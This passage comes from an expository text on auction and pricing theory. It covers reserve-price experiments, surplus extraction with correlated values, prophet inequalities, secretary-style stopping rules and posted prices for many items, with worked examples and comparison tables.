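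Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared a 30-day period in May and June 2008 with one in August, after the new reserves had taken full effect. The average page lost 0.9 advertisements relative to the control group. Revenue per keyword rose by almost 13 per cent, but this figure was unreliable because the number of searches for topics such as the Olympic Games had changed sharply between the two periods. Leaving out a single control keyword reduced the estimate to about 8 per cent. When they held each keyword's number of searches at its earlier level, the increase was 2.7 per cent (p < 0.0001).

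| Keywords | Estimated change in revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| Estimated best reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Estimated best reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | about +2.5% |

The theory predicts the larger gain on keywords with few advertisers. It does not predict the loss on keywords with low estimated reserves, though these brought in only 7 per cent of revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that the quality adjustment pushed some advertisers' reserves below the old 10 cents. The experiment is good evidence that reserves based on estimated distributions can raise more revenue than a uniform reserve that a company has tuned for years. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, since the results did not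 differ systematically between keywords whose reserves moved 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the way to the estimated optimum.

Gains are larger when the baseline is an auction with no reserve. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* describes a field experiment in which a major publisher earned 35 per cent more with reserve prices than with a reserve of zero.

### Correlated values and side bets

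Even the optimal auction leaves the bidders some of the gain from trade, because they know their values and the seller does not. In the uniform example they keep 1/6 on average. The derivation relied on independence when it used the same probabilities for the rivals' values whatever the bidder's own value. If values are correlated, those probabilities change with the bidder's own value, and the seller can use this to earn more. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) gives the exact conditions under which an auction can earn as much on average as a seller who knows every bidder's value.

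Myerson had already given an example with correlated values, in which two bidders each value an item at 10 or at 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. Whatever a bidder's own value, the rival has the same value with probability 2/3. A second-price auction earns 40 on average. A reserve of 100 raises this to 66⅔, and a seller who knew both values would earn 70.

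To earn 70, the seller can run the second-price auction and add a side bet on the rival's report. Whether or not they win the item, each bidder receives 30 if the rival reports 10 and pays 60 if the rival reports 100. The bet gives bidders no reason to lie, because a bidder's own report does not affect it. A bidder with value 10 gains nothing in the auction, and the bet is worth 2/3 · 30 − 1/3 · 60 = 0 to them. A bidder with value 100 gains 90 in the auction when the rival has value 10, or 1/3 · 90 = 30 on average, and the bet is worth 1/3 · 30 − 2/3 · 60 = −30. The item always goes to a bidder who values it most, and neither type gains anything on average, so the seller's expected revenue equals the item's full expected value.

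*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) attributes this construction to Crémer and McLean. With more than two types, the seller needs a bet whose average cost to each type equals that type's gain in the auction. Such a bet always exists if the types' probabilities for the rivals' values are linearly independent, meaning that no type's probabilities are a weighted sum of the other types', even with negative weights.

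Myerson's own version applied the bet only to a bidder who reports 10. That bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 otherwise. The bet's expected value is 0 for a bidder whose value is 10 and −15 for one whose value is 100. That loss exactly cancels the expected gain from falsely reporting 10 to buy at a lower price. But honesty is best only if the rival is also honest, and the auction has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always report 10.

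### What the side bets require

The bets grow as the correlation weakens. Suppose the rival has the same value with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3. Both types then have nearly the same beliefs about the rival's value, so only a very large bet costs one type much more than the other. To leave both types with zero expected surplus, each bidder must receive about 1,080 if the rival reports 10 and pay about 1,125 if the rival reports 100, for an item worth at most 100. If the values are independent, both types have the same beliefs and no bet works.

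The same example shows how precise the prior must be. If the seller uses these bets but the values are independent, a bidder with value 10 loses about 22 on average by taking part. If the true probability is 0.52, a bidder with value 100 loses about 23.

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) studies a seller who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some set. Full extraction remains possible if the sets are small, because the seller can design bets that work for every belief in them, but it fails once the sets overlap too much. In one version, each type's belief may shift a fraction ε of its probability anywhere, and in the example with 0.51, full extraction fails once ε exceeds about 2 per cent. With enough overlap, the seller can offer only a single contract to all types, and sometimes can do no better than charging everyone what the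 lowest type would pay.

Fu and colleagues are less inclined to blame the prior. They consider a seller who has a finite list of candidate distributions, each allowing full extraction, and sees past values drawn from the true one. Guessing the distribution from the samples and running the auction designed for it can fail badly, since two candidates may be almost impossible to tell apart. But if the bets depend on the samples as well as on the rivals' reports, one auction can achieve full extraction under every candidate. A single sample is enough if the candidates are linearly independent. They conclude that the more doubtful assumptions are that bidders know the distribution exactly and care only about their average gain.

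It is also unclear how often the required correlation occurs. For a fixed, finite number of types, almost every prior satisfies the Crémer–McLean condition, which made the result seem nearly universal. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) showed that this depends on the family of priors. If bidders with different values can have the same beliefs about their rivals, any bet has the same expected cost for them, so the seller cannot extract the full surplus from both. If a family contains such a prior and also contains all mixtures of its members, almost no prior in it allows full extraction. Later work using a different definition of "almost" reached the opposite conclusion.

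The most practical objection is that bidders can lose money. Even in Myerson's mild example, a bidder with value 10 who wins nothing may owe 60. Bidders who dislike risk, have little cash or can walk away afterwards will not accept such terms, and bidders who collude can defeat them. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general if no bidder may ever end up worse off by taking part. A seller can still use correlation without side bets. In Amir Ronen's auction, the seller offers the highest bidder the most profitable price given the other bids. This earns at least half of the most that any truthful auction can earn without ever leaving a bidder worse off. In the example with values 10 and 100, Ronen's price is always 100, and the seller earns 66⅔ of the possible 70.

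## Selling one item by posted prices

Ronen's auction, like Myerson's, needs all the bids before it can sell anything. Someone selling a used car usually meets buyers one at a time, and a buyer who leaves without the car soon finds a different one. Such a seller can quote each buyer a price and sell to the first who accepts. This is truthful, and buyers reveal only whether they accept, not their values. But the seller must decide whether to let the first buyer go before meeting the second.

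Suppose for now that the seller only wants the item to go to someone who values it highly, like the person in *Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) who wants a used bicycle to go to somebody who will make good use of it. Buyers arrive one at a time, with independent values v₁, …, vₙ drawn from known distributions. The benchmark is M, the expected highest value, which a seller who could foresee every value would achieve. Mathematicians call this imaginary seller a prophet, and a guarantee relative to M a prophet inequality.

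### Half the expected maximum

If the seller charges every buyer M/2, the expected value of whoever gets the item is at least M/2, counting 0 if nobody buys. Kleinberg and Weinberg proposed this price and gave a short proof in *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (2012). Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston had published the inequality in the late 1970s, crediting the factor of 1/2 to D. J. H. Garling, and Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a single price achieves this factor.

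The proof splits the winner's value into the seller's revenue and the buyer's surplus, which is the value minus the price. If the price is p and somebody buys with probability q, the expected revenue is pq.

Buyer i gains vᵢ − p if vᵢ is above p and the item is still there. Whether it is still there depends only on the earlier buyers' values, which are independent of vᵢ. The probability that it is still there is at least 1 − q, because with probability 1 − q nobody buys at all. Write (x)⁺ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Buyer i's expected surplus is then at least (1 − q) · E[(vᵢ − p)⁺], and adding up the buyers gives

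total surplus ≥ (1 − q) · (E[(v₁ − p)⁺] + … + E[(vₙ − p)⁺]) ≥ (1 − q)(M − p).

The last step holds because the sum includes the buyer with the highest value, whose excess over p is on average at least M − p. With p = M/2, the revenue is qM/2 and the surplus is at least (1 − q)M/2, so their sum is at least M/2. If the item usually sells, the seller's revenue is high, and if it seldom sells, most buyers find it available.

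The same inequality applies to Samuel-Cahn's price, which sells with probability exactly 1/2. The total is then at least p/2 + (M − p)/2 = M/2, whatever p is. Correa and colleagues note that any price between hers and M/2 also works. The seller therefore needs to know very little about the prior and nothing about the order of arrival. Kleinberg and Weinberg's proof still holds if an opponent chooses the next buyer after seeing the earlier buyers' values.

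Ann's value is again uniform on [0,1] and Ben's on [0,2]. The expected higher value is 13/12, or about 1.08, so the price is half of that, about 0.54. The winner's expected value is about 0.86 if Ann comes first and 1.02 if Ben does, both well above the guaranteed 0.54.

### Why no rule guarantees more

Suppose the first buyer's value is always 1, and the second buyer's is 1/ε with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. Selling to the first buyer yields 1. Waiting for the second yields ε · 1/ε = 1 on average, and so does choosing randomly between the two. The prophet gets 1/ε when the second buyer's value is high and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + (1 − ε) = 2 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the prophet averages 1.99, while the seller can average at most 1.

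The best possible rule also gets 1 in this example, so the factor of 1/2 is not due to using a single price. The rule is found by working backwards from the last buyer, whom it always accepts. It accepts an earlier buyer only if that buyer's value exceeds what the seller expects to get from the later buyers.

The guarantee holds for a seller, who wants a high price, but not for a buyer, who wants a low one. A buyer who must buy one item may face a first offer of 1 and a second offer that is 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Every rule pays 1 on average, but the prophet pays only ε, so no constant factor holds for all distributions. Li and Wu (2026) show in *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs* that a guarantee is still possible if the buyer knows the range of possible prices. When the highest possible price is b times the lowest, the best factor for independent prices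 grows like √b.

### Selling without a prior

Without a prior, the order of arrival matters far more, and in the worst order no rule guarantees a constant fraction of the highest value for every number of buyers n. Suppose the buyers' values are 1, 100, 10,000 and so on, up to a point the seller does not know, after which every value is 0. The rule sells to buyer j with some probability aⱼ if the growth lasts that long. These n probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or less. If the growth ends at that buyer, the seller collects on average at most 1/n + 1/100 of the highest value, and a larger growth factor brings this limit closer to 1/n. Choosing one of the n buyers uniformly at random achieves 1/n.

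The prior raises the guarantee to 1/2 only because the values are independent. It does not help if they may be correlated. Suppose the first value is 1, and each later value is 100 times the previous one with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. Selling now and waiting then always have the same expected value, so no rule earns more than 1 on average, while the highest of the n values averages almost n. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (2026) confirms that 1/n is the best possible fraction for correlated values.

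A seller who knows nothing in advance about the buyers' values benefits when they arrive in random order. The classic version is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. Esfandiari, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2015), in *Prophet Secretary*, trace the solution to Eugene Dynkin in 1963. The employer rejects roughly the first 37 per cent of candidates and then hires the first one who is better than all of them.

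To see where the 37 per cent comes from, let each candidate arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, and let the employer reject everyone before time s. Suppose the best candidate arrives at a time t after s. The employer hires this candidate if the best of the earlier arrivals came before s, which has probability s/t. Averaging over t gives

∫ₛ¹ (s/t) dt = s · ln(1/s),

which is largest at s = 1/e, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. The employer therefore gets the best candidate with probability 0.37, and at least 0.37 of the best candidate's value on average. A seller can copy the rule by asking the early buyers for their values and charging later ones the highest of these. The early buyers have no reason to lie, since they cannot win.

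### From value to revenue

Mohammad Hajiaghayi, Robert Kleinberg and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2007 that posting the thresholds from prophet inequalities as prices gives a truthful mechanism. The price M/2 guarantees value, but the buyer keeps some of it, so the seller needs to use the prior differently to guarantee revenue. Shuchi Chawla, Jason Hartline, David Malec and Balasubramanian Sivan extended the approach to revenue in 2010, using Myerson's virtual values.

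The expected revenue of a truthful mechanism, including one that posts prices, equals the winner's expected virtual value. The seller can therefore apply the prophet inequality to virtual values, with negative ones counted as 0. The prophet's expected result is then the expected highest virtual value, which is the expected revenue R of Myerson's auction. If the seller accepts the first buyer whose virtual value is at least R/2, the expected revenue is at least R/2. When the distributions are regular, a buyer's virtual value rises with their value, so the seller can apply this rule by offering each buyer a price. Ironing extends the guarantee to other distributions.

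With Ann's and Ben's virtual values of 2a − 1 and 2b − 2, R is 31/48, or about 0.646, and the threshold is half of that, 0.323. Their virtual values reach the threshold when Ann's value is 0.66 and Ben's is 1.16, so these are their prices. Ann accepts with probability 0.34, for an expected revenue of 0.224, and Ben accepts with probability 0.42, for an expected revenue of 0.487. If Ann comes first, the seller earns 0.224 + 0.66 · 0.487 ≈ 0.55 on average. If Ben comes first, the seller earns 0.487 + 0.58 · 0.224 ≈ 0.62. The order matters because Ann may take the item at 0.66 when Ben would have paid 1.16.

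A seller who knows the order can do slightly better by working backwards. The seller offers the second buyer the monopoly price, and sets the first buyer's price so that they buy only if their virtual value exceeds the revenue expected from the second.

| Expected revenue | Ann first | Ben first |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of 0.66 for Ann and 1.16 for Ben | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Best prices for the order (Ann 0.75, Ben 1; or Ben 1.125, Ann 0.50) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
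| One price of 0.82 for both | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Myerson's auction | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Charging both buyers the same price loses little revenue in this example, but it can lose much more in others. Jin and colleagues proved that with regular distributions, the best personal prices can earn up to 2.62 times as much as the best common price. If all buyers have the same regular distribution, a single price earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the revenue of Myerson's auction.

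### What the order of arrival is worth

A factor of 1/2 is the best possible when the buyers arrive in the worst order. In the example with a sure value of 1 and a long shot, a seller who can choose the order does as well as the prophet by putting the long shot first and keeping the sure buyer as a fallback. If the order is random, the long shot comes first half the time. The seller's expected value is nearly 2 in that order and 1 in the other, which on average is about 3/4 of the prophet's.

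Esfandiari and colleagues, who introduced the random-order problem, proved that no guarantee for it can exceed 3/4 of M. They also showed that prices should fall over time. Charging 5M/9 to the first half of the buyers and M/3 to the second half guarantees 5/9 of M. With a separate price for each buyer, the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as the number of buyers grows. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) raised the guarantee to 0.688 by separately handling the buyer most likely to have a very high value.

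Li (2026) proved the current record of 0.7005 in November 2026, in *Breaking 0.70 in Prophet Secretary Using Only the Mean*. Li's price starts at 0.74M and falls to 0 at the end. For the first 84 per cent of the time, a buyer must also have the highest value so far. Mahdian, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain why such a condition helps in *Additively Competitive Secretaries*. In their example, one buyer is worth 1 and many are worth almost exactly 1/2 each. With a falling price alone, the seller sells to one of the crowd as soon as the price reaches 1/2, and misses the best buyer if that buyer comes later. The extra condition rules out most of the crowd, because few of them beat everyone who came earlier. Under their version of the rule, the seller gets the best buyer more than 66 per cent of the time.

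Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* that a price falling on a schedule fixed in advance and scaled only to M cannot guarantee more than 0.6945. Li's rule avoids this limit because it responds to earlier buyers. But it needs the values of buyers who declined, and a refusal reveals only that the buyer's value was below the price. A seller who knows the distributions can replace each missing value with a random draw from the part of that buyer's distribution below the price, which leaves the expected result unchanged.

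When the seller chooses the order, the guarantee is now 0.7450, up from 0.7258 in 2023. Peng and Tang reached it in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (October 2026). They draw a random arrival time for each buyer from a distribution designed for that buyer, and lower the buyer's threshold over time. They choose the distributions and thresholds so that a buyer with any given value wins with exactly 0.745 times the probability that this value is the highest. Summing over buyers and values gives 0.745 of M. Part of the proof is a computer calculation that bounds every rounding error.

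This is nearly the limit. If all the buyers have the same distribution, the order makes no difference, and in that case the best fraction is exactly 0.7454. This constant c is the solution of

∫₀¹ dx / (x − x ln x + 1/c − 1) = 1.

| Order of arrival | Best guarantee so far | No rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.7005 | 0.7235 |
| Chosen by the seller | 0.7450 | 0.7454 |
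| Irrelevant (identical distributions) | 0.7454 | 0.7454 |

Choosing the order therefore provably gives a better worst-case guarantee than a random order, but only by a few per cent of M.

### Pricing and stopping are the same problem

Chawla and colleagues' argument turns any guarantee for stopping rules into a guarantee for prices. In 2019, José Correa and three co-authors proved the converse, that any guarantee for prices gives one for stopping rules, so prices cannot earn more than the table suggests. Peng and Tang note that this equivalence holds for each of the arrival orders above.

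The converse requires a way to turn a random reward X into a buyer. Whenever the reward is x, let the buyer's value be the average of all rewards of at least x, that is, E[X | X ≥ x]. If the seller charges this amount, the buyer accepts when the reward is x or more, so the expected revenue is

Pr[X ≥ x] · E[X | X ≥ x].

Each of a gambler's random rewards can be replaced by a buyer, with a price for each reward level x that earns in expectation what the gambler expects to collect at that step by accepting rewards of x or more. The buyer's virtual value is then x, so Myerson's auction earns the prophet's expected reward. For example, a reward uniform on [0,1] becomes a buyer with value v uniform on [1/2,1], whose virtual value is 2v − 1. Any set of prices for these buyers gives a stopping rule with the same expected result, so any limit on what stopping rules can achieve also applies to prices.

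In the example with the sure reward of 1 and the long shot, the first buyer's value is 1. The second buyer's value is 1/ε when the reward is 1/ε, and 1, the average reward, when the reward is 0. The seller can earn at most 1 in expectation from the second buyer, either with a price of 1, which the buyer always accepts, or with a price of 1/ε, which the buyer accepts with probability ε. A price of 1 also earns 1 from the first buyer, so the best posted prices in that order earn 1. Myerson's auction first offers the item to the second buyer at 1/ε and, if that buyer refuses, sells it to the first at 1, which earns 2 − ε in expectation.

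The figures in the table therefore also apply to revenue, with Myerson's auction as the benchmark. A seller facing buyers with identical distributions can earn 74.5 per cent of that auction's revenue by offering each buyer a price in turn. *Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* (2026) cites a later reduction that gives every prophet inequality a posted-price version.

### The shortfall in absolute terms

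A guaranteed ratio does not limit the seller's absolute loss, which can be arbitrarily large if the values are unbounded. But if all values lie in [0,1], the best rule's expected result falls short of M by at most 1/4. Hill and Kertz (1981) proved this in *Additive comparisons of stop rule and supremum expectations* and showed that no smaller bound holds. The loss is exactly 1/4 when the first value is 1/2 and the second is 1 or 0 with equal probability, since any rule then expects at most 1/2 and the prophet expects 3/4.

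The bound has a short proof. Let V be the best rule's expected result, and let Vᵢ be its expected result if only buyers i, i + 1, …, n remain, so that V₁ = V and the value after the last buyer is 0. The best rule accepts buyer i when vᵢ exceeds Vᵢ₊₁, so E[(vᵢ − Vᵢ₊₁)⁺] = Vᵢ − Vᵢ₊₁. Now let yᵢ = (vᵢ − V)⁺/(1 − V), which lies between 0 and 1. Since vᵢ is at most 1 and Vᵢ₊₁ is at most V, yᵢ is at most (vᵢ − Vᵢ₊₁)⁺/(1 − Vᵢ₊₁). Taking averages gives

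1 − E[yᵢ] ≥ (1 − Vᵢ)/(1 − Vᵢ₊₁).

When we multiply these inequalities for all buyers, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave 1 − V. The largest yᵢ is at most 1 − (1 − y₁)…(1 − yₙ), and because the values are independent, the average of this bound is at most V. So the highest value exceeds V by at most V(1 − V) on average. That product is never more than 1/4 and is much smaller when V is close to 0 or 1.

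For identical distributions the gap shrinks to about 0.111, a constant from Hill and Kertz (1982), *Comparisons of Stop Rule and Supremum Expectations of I.I.D. Random Variables*. Kleiner (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Difference Prophet Inequalities for Randomized Single-Threshold Rules*, calculated the gap when a seller uses one price for everyone except the last buyer, who gets the item at any value if it is still unsold. With two buyers this is the best rule, and the gap is at most 1/16, which occurs when the values 0, 1/2 and 1 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With more buyers the largest gap rises towards 0.1736, so a seller who uses one price for simplicity may lose about 0.06 more than necessary.

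Mahdian and colleagues applied the additive measure to a seller who knows that the values lie in [0,1] but has no prior. The secretary rule does badly by this measure because, if one value is 1 and the rest are close to 0, it misses the 1 with probability 0.63. If the seller instead sells only to a buyer whose value is the highest so far and exceeds a falling threshold, the shortfall is at most 0.190. No rule can guarantee a shortfall below 0.152.

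| What the seller knows | Order | Fraction of the highest value | Largest shortfall, values in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distributions | Worst possible | 1/n | 0.368 |
| Nothing about the distributions | Random | 0.368 | between 0.152 and 0.190 |
| Independent distributions | Worst possible | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One distribution shared by all buyers | Irrelevant | 0.745 | 0.111 |

A seller with no prior who meets buyers in random order does better by the additive measure, and worse by the ratio, than a seller who knows every distribution but faces the worst order. The rankings differ because the range [0,1] gives information about scale, and the ratio does not depend on that information.

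For revenue, the buyers' order does not affect the best possible guarantee. Mahdian and colleagues compared the revenue from posted prices with the highest value and found that the smallest shortfall that can be guaranteed is 1/e, or about 0.368, whether the buyers' values are arbitrary or random and whether their order is random or the worst possible. Bergemann and Schlag's random price guarantees the same shortfall with a single buyer.

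## Pricing many items from expected contributions

Suppose a seller has m items, such as concert seats, and n buyers whose values are independent and follow known distributions. The buyers arrive one at a time, and each buys whatever they like best among the unsold items at the posted prices. The seller wants to maximise the buyers' total value for what they get. The benchmark is E[OPT], the expected total value of the best allocation.

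With one item, half the expected highest value was a good price. To extend this to many items, suppose for now that each buyer wants only one item. Each item's contribution is how much the buyer who gets it in the best allocation values it, or 0 if nobody gets it. The seller prices each item at half its expected contribution under the prior.

For example, Ann values a balcony seat at 4, and a front seat at 12 or 4 with equal probability. Ben values the balcony seat at 2 and the front seat at 8. If Ann's value for the front seat is 12, the best assignment gives it to her and the balcony seat to Ben, for a total value of 14. Otherwise the best assignment swaps the seats, for a total of 12. The front seat therefore contributes 12 or 8, and the balcony seat 2 or 4. Each price is half the average contribution, so the front seat costs 5 and the balcony seat 1.50. If Ann comes first, she buys the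 right seat in both cases, and the average total is 13, the best possible. If Ben comes first, he always buys the front seat, and the total is 12.

Charging half the contribution makes sense even when the seller knows every value, as Kesselheim (2021) illustrates in *Posted Prices with Incomplete Information*. Suppose two buyers both value item B at 100. The first also values A at 1, and the second values C at 1. Prices of 99 for B and 0 for the others clear the market, but each buyer is then indifferent between B and their other item. If both choose the other item, the total value is 2 instead of 101. If B is priced at 50 instead, whichever buyer arrives first strictly prefers B, the other buyer takes their other item, and the total is 101.

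### An item is either sold or free

These prices guarantee half of E[OPT] whatever order the buyers arrive in, as Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014) proved in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*. As with one item, the proof adds the seller's revenue to the buyers' surplus. Let pⱼ be the price of item j and sⱼ the probability that it sells. The expected revenue is the sum of pⱼsⱼ over all items.

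Bounding the surplus takes more care, because the other buyers' values determine both which item the best allocation assigns to a buyer and whether that item is still unsold. A hypothetical strategy avoids this dependence. Buyer i draws values for all the other buyers from the prior and finds the best allocation for those values and i's own real values. If this allocation assigns item j to buyer i, they buy it, provided that it is unsold and costs less than their value vᵢⱼ. A real buyer does at least as well because they pick their favourite item.

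Whether j is unsold now depends only on the real earlier buyers, who have no connection with the imaginary ones. The probability is at least 1 − sⱼ, so buyer i's expected surplus is at least the sum over items of

(1 − sⱼ) · E[(vᵢⱼ − pⱼ)⁺ · 1(the best allocation gives j to i)],

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Imaginary and real values have the same distribution, so we can read "the best allocation" as the real one. Now add up the buyers. Item j's average contribution is 2pⱼ, and at most one buyer gets it and pays pⱼ, so the expectations add up to at least 2pⱼ − pⱼ = pⱼ. Hence

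revenue + surplus ≥ Σ pⱼsⱼ + Σ pⱼ(1 − sⱼ) = Σ pⱼ = E[OPT]/2.

Each item contributes at least pⱼ to welfare on average, through revenue if it sells and through surplus if it is still available for the buyer who should get it. No rule can guarantee a fraction above 1/2, since that is already the limit for one item.

### Buyers who want bundles

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier proved their theorem for a much larger class of buyers, those with fractionally subadditive (XOS) valuations. Such a buyer has several possible uses for the items, as a photographer might use camera equipment to film weddings or wildlife. Each item has a fixed value under each use, and a bundle is worth the total under its best use. The class includes every valuation with diminishing returns, where an item adds less to a larger bundle.

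An item's contribution is now its value to the buyer who receives it in the best allocation, when that buyer puts the whole bundle to its best use. If some of those items have already been sold, the buyer can still put the rest to the same use, so the remaining items are together worth at least the sum of their contributions. The proof then works item by item as before. Errors of at most δ in each of the m prices lower the guarantee by at most mδ, so the seller can estimate the prices by simulating buyers from the prior. If the buyers arrive in random order, the best known guarantee rises from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

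Dütting and colleagues found a general condition under which such prices work. It concerns a seller who knows all the values. Let OPT be the best total value, and OPT(x) the best total that the seller can still add after selling x. Prices are (α, β)-balanced if, for every x,

- the price of x is at least (OPT − OPT(x))/α, and
- the price of anything the seller can still sell after x is at most β · OPT(x).

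The first condition makes the price of x cover part of the value that selling x displaces. The second keeps what remains affordable. If balanced prices exist for every possible set of values, a seller who knows only the prior can post α/(1 + αβ) times their average and obtain at least 1/(1 + αβ) of E[OPT]. For a single item, a price equal to the highest value is (1, 1)-balanced, so the guarantee is again half the expected highest value. Prices equal to the items' contributions to XOS buyers are also (1, 1)-balanced. When the seller is dividing a limited capacity, such as space in a lorry, balanced prices guarantee 1/3 of E[OPT] if no buyer needs more than half of the capacity.

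When items are worth more together, item prices can perform poorly even if the seller knows every value. Suppose one buyer values any single item at 1, and another needs all d items and values the set at d. If every price is above 1, nobody buys. If some price is below 1 and the first buyer arrives first, they take the cheapest item and the second buyer can't get the full set. Either way, the total value is at most 1 instead of d. *Optimal Item Pricing in Online Combinatorial Auctions* shows that when no buyer wants more than d items, the best guarantee for item prices is 1/(d + 1) of E[OPT], and that prices achieving it can be computed efficiently.

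### When contributions do not add up

A valuation is subadditive if two bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. This is the broadest usual definition of items that are not complements, and it includes valuations that are not XOS. Suppose a buyer values any one or two of three items at 1, and all three at 2. If the three contributions add up to 2, some pair contributes at least 4/3 but is worth only 1. So if one item is already sold, the other two may be worth less to the buyer than the sum of their contributions. For m items, replacing a subadditive valuation with the nearest XOS one can lose a factor of order log m, and for years the best guarantee had this loss.

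Balanced prices add up to roughly the value of the best allocation, so buyers can afford nearly everything. Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier (2020), in *An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, instead set higher prices, which steer buyers towards smaller bundles that hold much of the value. This reduced the loss to a factor of order log log m.

The argument uses a game over the bundle U that a buyer receives in the best allocation. The buyer picks a random subset S of U that contains each item with probability at most q. An opponent, representing earlier sales, independently removes a random set T that also contains each item with probability at most q. An item is therefore in both S and T with probability at most q². Let f(q) be the highest expected value of any random subset of U that contains each item with probability at most q. Because the buyer's valuation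 is subadditive, removing T lowers the expected value of S by at most f(q²), so a buyer who picks the best S keeps at least f(q) − f(q²).

Suppose q takes the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the last, until q is below 1/m². The differences add up to at least f(1/2) − f(1/m²). The first term is at least half the value of U, since the buyer can take all of U with probability 1/2, and the second is negligible for large m. At least one q therefore leaves the buyer at least about half the value of U divided by the number of steps. The number of steps grows like log log m and is six for a million items.

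### A constant without item prices

*A Constant Factor Prophet Inequality for Online Combinatorial Auctions* (Correa and Cristi, 2023) removed the dependence on m and guaranteed 1/6, but its mechanism does not use item prices. Before the sale, the seller draws an imaginary copy of every buyer. Each copy gives every item a random score that depends on the copy's valuation, and an item's threshold is the highest score it receives from any copy. Each real buyer draws scores in the same way and receives every remaining item on which their score beats the threshold.

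The 1/6 guarantee combines a factor of 2 and a factor of 3, both of which come from symmetry. Real and imaginary scores have the same distribution, so the set of items where the highest real score wins has the same distribution as the set where the highest imaginary score wins. The two sets together contain every item, so by subadditivity each is worth at least half of the total on average. This bounds the loss from earlier sales by a factor of 2. The factor of 3 arises because a buyer's scores must compete with two independent sets of rival scores. If the buyer's scores have the same distribution as the rivals', the buyer wins at least a third of the value on average. Correa and Cristi proved that suitable scores exist for all buyers at once, but gave no efficient way to find them.

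This rule assumes that the seller sees each buyer's valuation, but prices can remove that need if the seller knows the order of arrival. Working backwards from the last buyer, as with one item, the seller calculates the value expected from later buyers for every possible set of leftover items. The price of a bundle is the amount by which selling it would reduce that expected value. At these prices, each buyer's favourite bundle is the one that the best sequential rule would choose, so the mechanism is truthful and achieves at least 1/6. But the prices apply to whole bundles, depend on who is buying and what is left, and may take too long to calculate.

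*Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (MacRury, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to generate the scores. Each buyer draws a tentative bundle. The procedure simulates rival bundles, recursively scores their overlap with the buyer's bundle, and then adds 1. The guarantee can be made arbitrarily close to 1/6, and is about 0.183 if all buyers have the same distribution. The algorithm still needs to see each valuation, and it remains open whether item prices can achieve a constant-factor guarantee. *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) obtains a constant-factor guarantee from only one past draw of each buyer.

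The best known constant for subadditive buyers is 1/4, which Kroll and three co-authors approach with an efficient algorithm. Cristi and Zhang (2026) report this result in *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions is Less Than 1/2* and prove that subadditive buyers are strictly harder than XOS buyers. In their example with four buyers and 2,593 items, no rule achieves a ratio above 1/2 − 1/70,000. A version with more buyers lowers this upper bound to about 0.444.

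Four is the smallest number for which this can happen. With three buyers, let f(R) be the third buyer's expected value for the set R. The seller picks one of the first two buyers at random, ignores the other, and divides the items between the chosen buyer and the third so as to maximise the expected total. If the best division between the first two buyers alone is S and T, the seller's expected result is at least half of

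v₁(S) + f(T) + v₂(T) + f(S) ≥ v₁(S) + v₂(T) + f(M),

where M is the set of all items. The right side is at least what the prophet expects, given the first two valuations.

### Truthful mechanisms without a prior

With unlimited computation, a seller who could gather all the buyers at once would not need the prior. The Clarke–Groves mechanism, used earlier for the footbridge decision, can also allocate items truthfully and achieves OPT on every input. But it needs the exact best allocation, which is generally intractable to find, and buyers may have to report a value for every bundle. With 30 items there are more than a billion bundles. The prior makes it possible to give a guarantee for a simple truthful mechanism that works even when buyers arrive and leave at different times.

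Efficient algorithms that ignore incentives achieve 1 − 1/e of OPT for XOS buyers and close to 1/2 for subadditive ones. It is harder to be both efficient and truthful. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) presents the best prior-free mechanism for XOS buyers, which loses a factor of order log log m, where m is the number of items. Two decades of work had brought the factor down from √m, which is 1,000 for a million items. For subadditive buyers, the mechanism in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla, 2020) loses a factor of order (log log m)³.

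| Buyers | Item prices, known prior | Any sequential rule, known prior | Truthful and efficient, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOS | 1/2 | 1/2 | order 1/log log m |
| Subadditive | order 1/log log m | at least 1/4, at most 0.444 | order 1/(log log m)³ |

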